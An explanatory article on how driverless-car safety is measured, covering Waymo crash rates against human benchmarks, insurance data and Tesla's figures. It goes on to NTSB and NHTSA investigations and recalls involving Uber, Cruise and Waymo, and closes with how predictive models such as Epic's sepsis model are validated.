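If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of a rate based on n crashes then has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √n, which is 1 ÷ 8 for 64 crashes. The ratio of the two rates is 0.315, so its 95% interval runs from

0.315 ÷ e^(1.96 ÷ 8) = 0.25

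to

0.315 × e^(1.96 ÷ 8) = 0.40

The reduction is therefore between 60% and 75%. The human count is so large that it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty.

This interval allows for chance but not for the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, which matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes.

| Which of the 372 crashes count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
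|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those with police involvement (estimated) | About 83 | 1.7 | 59% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The estimate in the second row comes from a check in the study. The companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers coded "no", 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group. Teoh and colleagues reasonably take this pattern as a sign of consistent coding. They also infer that their method counts too many crashes, which doesn't follow. Because the "no" group is so large, the same percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 180 may be too high.

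The main result would hold even if many crashes were miscoded. Waymo would have needed 203 police-reportable crashes to match the human rate, so 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers coded "no" would have to have been police-reportable.

The results vary widely between cities. The table gives exact Poisson intervals, because some of the counts are very small.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
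|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it is almost no evidence of how safely Waymo drives there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance. One fewer Waymo crash would have changed the result to a 48% reduction.

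The human crash rates are uncertain, even though they are based on very large counts. Arizona drivers must report crashes with damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the human rate in Phoenix. The federal mileage estimate for the San Francisco area rose by 29% in 2024, while the one for Phoenix fell by 18%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how states report, but their checks found little effect on the overall result. The mix of cities also has little effect. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

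In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars hit the other vehicle from behind only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, although the uncertainty range for that figure just includes no difference. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the sample was too small to show much. The true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

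### Waymo's own figures

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. They focused on outcomes that are easier to identify in both Waymo's and human drivers' crash records, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, so they mostly didn't have to judge which crashes a person would report to the police. The human benchmark uses police records and mileage from the same counties, covers only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for unreported cases. The largest reduction relative to the benchmark was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

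The main statistical weakness at 56.7 million miles was the small number of crashes in each of the eleven crash types. The mileage data also give only annual averages, so the benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo applies the same method to new data every few months. The update it published in September 2026 covers 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 the benchmark predicts (95% interval about 79% to 85%). Waymo had reported the same reduction at 170 million miles. The fleet is growing quickly, and from April through June 2026 it drove about 51 million miles, slightly more than the whole IIHS study covered.

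| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not covered |

Waymo's own rate differs little from city to city, so most of the variation in the reductions comes from the human benchmark. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is almost exactly the IIHS rate divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported injuries. In San Francisco, it is 3.6 times the corrected IIHS rate. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for dense San Francisco,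 but with the corrected IIHS rates, the reduction across the four cities would be about 68% instead of 82%.

The reductions also depend on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo reports 9 crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected; the IIHS study had too few of these crashes to assess.

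Serious injuries are still so rare that individual cases affect the estimate. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (three, against 58 expected), with an interval of 85% to 99%. It counts a crash only if it has obtained a police report that rates an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it marks cases without a report as unknown, so its count may be too low. IIHS found two driverless Waymo crashes before 2025 in which the company had reported a serious injury, and two fatal crashes followed in 2025. These add up to four crashes, one more than Waymo counts. The police may have rated one of the earlier injuries as less severe, or Waymo may not have obtained the report. Six crashes, twice Waymo's count, would still be a 90% reduction.

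### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's records of human drivers, which cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 9 property damage claims and 2 bodily injury claims, rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers.

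At the human claim rates, drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over that distance. With only two actual injury claims, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims is 71% to 99%. For property damage claims, it is 77% to 95%.

People usually make a liability claim because they think the other driver was responsible. Claims therefore reflect fault more closely than crash counts do, which include crashes in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo. But an injured person may claim long after a crash, so a recent fleet can look better than it will once all the claims have been filed. Waymo also helped to write the study and published it.

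Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar aids. These newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims than human-driven cars overall, so better equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Most driverless-car companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires only data on the crashes. The federal files contained 2,450 usable incidents from all operators, 828 of them from 2021 to 2024, the years with matching national data on human drivers' crashes. Jang used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the companies' descriptions into the government's crash types.

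Some apparent differences between driverless and human crashes disappeared when Jang changed the definition of a serious crash, but two held under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The turning result is less certain because the federal files provide no independent way to check how accurately the model identified those crashes.

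Jang also compared how often driverless cars hit others from behind with how often others hit them. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one vehicle in each role. For driverless cars it was 0.12, meaning they hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, so the pattern may hold for other companies, but the interval was very wide. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio and make a car look safer than it is, because others would hit it from behind more often. The IIHS finding that Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile makes that explanation less likely for Waymo.

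The mix of crash types does not measure how often the cars crash. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix.

Jang's warnings about the federal data also apply to other studies. In the full set of incidents, 791 crashes ended with only the driverless company's vehicle being towed, compared with 159 for the other vehicle. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Driverless cars therefore appear to have ten times the human share of serious reversing crashes if an analyst treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash, but none of those crashes count as serious if the analyst includes only tows of the other vehicle.

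Driverless cars sometimes travel empty, with no one inside to be hurt, which distorts comparisons of crash severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Jang points out that this correction is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times from empty ones.

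The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the narrative. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues relied on narratives to decide which vehicle had struck the other, so the 91% reduction they found in Waymo cars hitting others from behind may be too large. In 18% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, the narrative did not mention the deployment and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police.

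### Disputes about the results

Every crash rate for Waymo depends on mileage figures that Waymo supplies and nobody outside the company can check. A small error in those figures would not erase the 68% reduction in the IIHS study, which would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles while reporting 50 million.

Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower crash rate than the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are now. It would also be hard to compute a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo's collision tests instead use NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, but the results cover simulated conflicts rather than driving on a city's roads.

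Professional drivers might be a fairer standard for a taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. Its crash rates for the various groups ranged from 14 to 64 per million miles, many times the rates in the IIHS study, so comparing a rate from one study with a rate from the other would be misleading. It covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says no public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers would support a full comparison today.

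Waymo has a stronger answer to the objection that its cars sometimes drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Its injury counts include people outside the Waymo, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was 82% below the benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the difference.

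Robotaxis could also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that this might reduce or even reverse the benefit to a city as a whole. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its safety gain, which it considers unrealistic. By Waymo's own figures, the margin is wider for the miles its cars replace. Its cars have 18% of the human injury-crash rate per mile, so they would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced to cancel the gain. This calculation ignores any crashes that heavier traffic causes among other drivers.

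All these rates come from one company, Waymo, and this limitation is the hardest to address. Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's cars are safe, even if they use similar sensors on the same streets.

### Why Tesla's figures are not comparable

Tesla has published safety figures since 2018, mainly the number of miles its customers' cars travel per crash while its driver-assistance software is on. These are Level 2 cars, which a driver must supervise, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. They do not measure how often the cars would crash without a driver, since the driver may take over in time to prevent a crash.

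Tesla's long-running quarterly reports also compared different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, but the national average it printed beside them covered police-reported crashes in general, most of which are milder. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 1.06 crashes per million miles in which their own airbags deploy, while the IIHS figure for all police-reported crashes is 4.06. At these rates, a company whose cars were only as safe as human drivers would appear almost four times as safe if it compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes of human drivers.

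The roads differ as well, because people use driver assistance heavily on freeways, which have fewer intersections and pedestrians than the city streets where taxis drive. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car on the road.

Miles per crash is an awkward measure because the same gain in miles can mean different reductions in crashes. Waymo gives the example of one system that drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another that drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

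The federal reports aren't enough to compare crash rates fairly, because companies don't have to report minor crashes of Level 2 cars or the mileage of any kind of car. Tesla's driverless taxis fall under the same reporting rules as Waymo's, so a fair comparison of the two would be possible if Tesla published its taxis' driverless miles by city and month.

### Harm that crash rates miss

Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026), partly because a car can do harm, or come close to it, without hitting anything. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin caused no crash, so those incidents did not affect the company's crash rate. A car that blocked an ambulance would not affect it either, even if the delay killed the patient.

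A car can also contribute to a crash without being hit, as when a Waymo stopped on US 101 and two other vehicles collided. Companies must report crashes to which their cars allegedly contributed, but Waymo's comparison leaves out every crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. This is consistent with police data, which also omit vehicles that nobody hit. However, the comparison therefore misses any no-contact crashes that happen because driverless cars stop where human drivers would not.

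Waymo's published comparison also covers only ordinary streets, because the company considers its freeway mileage too small for a statistical test. The comparison therefore could not have shown the problems at construction zones that led California to order the cars off its freeways.

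## What investigations and recalls of driverless cars found

Investigations can cover the freeway driving and no-contact events that Waymo's crash comparison leaves out. An investigator starts with a single event and works out why it happened, usually with the company's logs.

### How a software recall works

NHTSA begins a defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff gather reports and send the manufacturer questions. The questions can be broad, as in the school bus investigation of Waymo, where NHTSA defined the system to include related software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle", which is broad enough to include remote assistance. If the agency still has concerns after reading the answers, it can move to an engineering analysis, press for a recall and eventually order one. It can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier recall fixed the defect.

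A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must file a report within five working days. An ordinary carmaker then writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so it may finish the repair before it files the report, and a recall doesn't have to take any cars off the road. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo about one recall, still requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, plus an amended filing once the company has a final remedy.

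The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend a company's permit within days.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator was behind the wheel. The system detected Herzberg almost six seconds before impact, and the NTSB's final report, published in November 2019, explains why this did not prevent the collision.

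Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Hard braking at the start of that second would have cut the impact speed to very roughly 15 to 20 miles per hour.

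Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17. The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had reduced its crews from two operators to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators' inattention.

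The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber suspended road tests for nine months. When it resumed them, it put two operators in each car, removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business to Aurora in December 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

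### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

In January 2024, Cruise published two reviews it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and, as programmed, pulled out of traffic, which is normally a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera recorded her legs. A rule that kept the car still after any possible contact with a person would have prevented the dragging. A remote worker with the authority to hold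 the car in place might also have prevented it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such collisions.

The second review, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covered what Cruise told officials. Many employees already knew about the dragging when the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and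 agreed to pay $500,000.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Without the full video of the collision, which another driver had started, regulators would have had only Cruise's written account.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus driver signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. In 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo going around such a bus while children were getting off. The car passed close to them, turned left across the front of the bus and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its document *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*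 (2025).

Waymo's explanation is in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The priority-vehicle feature predated the release but had not caused this behaviour before.

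Testing before the release should have caught the problem. A check of the prediction software alone could easily have missed it, because the fault lay in how another part of the system used the predictions. A simulation that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it too. Engineers needed to run the whole system beside a bus for as long as children take to board.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then went past. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Cars began receiving it on 5 November, and all affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo links the defect to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and to no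 collisions.

The Austin school district had meanwhile documented a series of incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update took 12 days to roll out, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

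The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request, saying the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. The refusal is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a temporary pause during those hours would have removed most of the risk while the company checked that the update worked.

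More violations followed in January 2026. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus, then passed it after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The December recall had changed how the software weighs staying still against clearing the road, which could not correct a worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, after four passenger vehicles had already passed the bus. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for either incident.

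On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew about happened after the fix. It also reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Topka's email already mentions the 19 in Austin, so that figure is at least a year old and leaves out the January violations.

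NHTSA has kept the total number of Waymo school bus incidents it counted confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

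The fix may have lowered the rate of violations even though most of them came after it, because Waymo's cars drove many more miles in the later period. They drove roughly 2 million miles a week in mid-2025, or about 18 million in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed repair. From April through June 2026 alone, they drove about 51 million. If the fix had halved the rate of violations per mile, those three months would still have produced about 40% more violations than the nine weeks before it, leaving aside school holidays. NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus in each period, and Waymo has not published that figure. The later incidents show that either the cause in the December filing was not the only one or the repair did not fully remove it.

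### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo's first repair did not stop its cars from entering freeway construction zones. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better procedures for responding to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

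According to Waymo, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, and both could happen together. A list of planned closures, checked before each trip, should have kept cars out of the Phoenix zones even when the software missed the signs. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its use of closure information and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

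Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred the company from its freeways starting 11 November. The state acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries in these closed-lane events, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

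A second recall, filed the same day, concerned people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember the officer and wait. Testing with an officer who stayed in full view would not have exposed the fault. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

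### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, the defect could cause its cars to slow for such water without stopping.

The sensors worked, so the failure was in the software's choice of response. The software may have treated the two kinds of road differently because stopping in a fast lane is also risky, although the filing gives no reason. Another safeguard, the limits on driving in heavy rain, was too loose to keep the car away from the flood.

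Waymo tightened those limits the same day. It changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads where and when flooding was more likely, and on 24 April it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. This interim remedy shrank the operational design domain and left the defect in the software. Such a restriction reduces service to passengers, but it is quick to make, and it is easier to trust than new software if Waymo can predict where floods will occur. The company could have used the same approach with school buses in Austin.

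### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to NHTSA's summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. Based on its model, the company said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If those figures are right, the car reacted very well once the child appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough before then, given the school and the time of day.

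Small differences in approach speed matter a great deal here. Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Going from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces it by

17² − 6² = 253

and the square root of 253 is about 16. A car that had arrived at 16 miles per hour and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just in time. The figures are approximate and the child was moving too, but a driver who had eased off a little near the school might well have avoided the collision altogether. No recall has followed from this case, and neither NHTSA nor the NTSB, which is also investigating, has published a conclusion.

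### When whole fleets stop

During San Francisco's power failure of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, according to the company, but many of the cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to answer confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and had kept them.

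The delay occurred because requests arrived faster than remote staff could answer them. If 700 cars send a request at the same moment to Waymo's 70 or so remote staff, and each answer takes 30 seconds, each worker has ten cars to handle and the last car waits five minutes. That car may need to ask again at the next junction. A test of how the remote centre copes when requests from one city arrive together should have revealed this problem, and a rule limiting the number of cars on the road when the queue grows should have reduced it. Waymo suspended its service during the outage. It later changed the software to take account of regional power failures, so that cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out, and said it would revise its emergency procedures.

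Neither Baidu nor the police have explained the stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan in as much technical detail as a US recall filing gives, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in the cars, the network or a central computer.

More stoppages have followed in San Francisco. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that traffic jams on 4 July and the earlier power-cut failures led the city's mayor to back a bill in Congress on driverless cars, particularly their encounters with emergency services. This matters greatly to local officials because a stalled fleet can block fire engines.

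### What earlier tests had covered

Published test methods touch on most of these failures, but few would have exposed them.

| Failure | Closest published test or criterion | How the failure could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | Collision avoidance tests, such as Waymo's | The scenario ends at the impact. |
| Car passes a stopped school bus | Waymo's release criterion on traffic rules | The car stops correctly at first. |
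| Car enters a closed freeway lane | The same criterion | Crews lay out signs and cones differently at each site. |
| Car drives into flood water | Waymo's simulated floods | Waymo's published example is a cul-de-sac, not a fast road. |
| Car hits a child near a school | Waymo's comparison with its model driver | The model starts at the car's own speed, however unwise. |
| Fleet stops in a power cut | Simulation of a dark junction | Only one car needs help at a time. |

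Only the Santa Monica collision closely resembles the scenarios that dominate Waymo's published collision tests, and the car's emergency response looks best in that case. This suggests that the tests work for the scenarios they cover. The other Waymo failures mostly concern what the car should do when two sensible aims conflict, such as waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way. A proof that the car keeps a safe distance would not help with that choice, and an onboard monitor that detects solid objects would not flag an empty lane beside a school bus.

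Engineers can turn each incident into new tests, but recreating it exactly is not enough. An exact simulation of the Atlanta bus incident would check only one street and one angle of approach. A better set of tests would vary how long the bus waits, which side the car comes from, whether other drivers pass the bus and whether the remote worker gives the right answer.

### From one case to a rate

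If a Waymo illegally passes a school bus because of its software, every car running the same release may do so in similar circumstances, so Waymo's recall forms estimate that 100% of the vehicles have the defect. One person's violation, by contrast, is little evidence of how other people drive. NHTSA reasoned similarly when it opened its first school bus investigation. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* quotes the agency's view that, with so many miles driven, the chance of earlier similar incidents was high.

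These recalls don't show how often the cars fail. Waymo's flooded-road recall covers 3,791 vehicles, but the filing describes one event, and nobody has published how many flooded roads Waymo's cars handled correctly. Counting recalls doesn't give a failure rate either, because a company that files one for every serious software fault will have more recalls than one that fixes its faults quietly.

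The number of known cases also depends on whether school buses have cameras. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, and the district could use such footage to document violations. A driverless car that illegally passed a bus without cameras might leave no record outside the company's own logs.

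## Checking predictions against recorded outcomes

Investigators can learn a lot from one crash, but a single wrong risk score usually goes unnoticed, so researchers judge a predictive system by comparing thousands of its predictions with what happened. They call this validating the model. The term has a narrower meaning here than in engineering, because a model can match the records well and still be useless.

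### Which records to test on

A model can do well on the records it learned from by memorising them. Developers therefore build it on some of their records and test it on the rest, known as held-out data. This internal validation exposes memorising, but for a hospital model, the held-out patients come from the same hospital, years and doctors as the others. A harder test is to build the model on patients from one period, such as 2018 to 2022, and test it on patients from a later one, such as 2023. Its accuracy may drop if doctors have changed which medical tests they order.

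External validation tests a model on people or places that were not used to build it. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Researchers trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and tested it without changes on 1.9 million people in Denmark.

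### Discrimination, calibration and alerts

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains AUC as the probability that the model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 8 and 4, and three patients without it have scores of 2, 3 and 5. Pairing each sepsis patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The sepsis patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

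The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a well-calibrated model doubled every patient's predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but the predicted risks would be twice as high as they should be. Researchers therefore check calibration separately, by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who fell ill.

A hospital also has to choose a threshold above which the software sends an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without it who don't. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, which matters most to a nurse who has just received one. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but brings more false alarms.

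### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model. They took the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared them with a definition of sepsis based on official US criteria. They counted only scores from before sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

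| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (33% sensitivity), and about one in eight of its alerts was correct (12% positive predictive value). Its specificity was 83%.

A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but sepsis is uncommon. In 1,000 hospital stays with a prevalence of 7%, 70 patients have sepsis and the model flags 33% of them, or about 23. The other 930 do not have sepsis, and the model flags 17% of them, or about 158. Only 23 of the 181 alerts are right. In general,

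PPV = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

where PPV is the positive predictive value, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the prevalence. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about one alert in three right. For half the alerts to be right at a prevalence of 7%, the specificity would have to be 97.5%.

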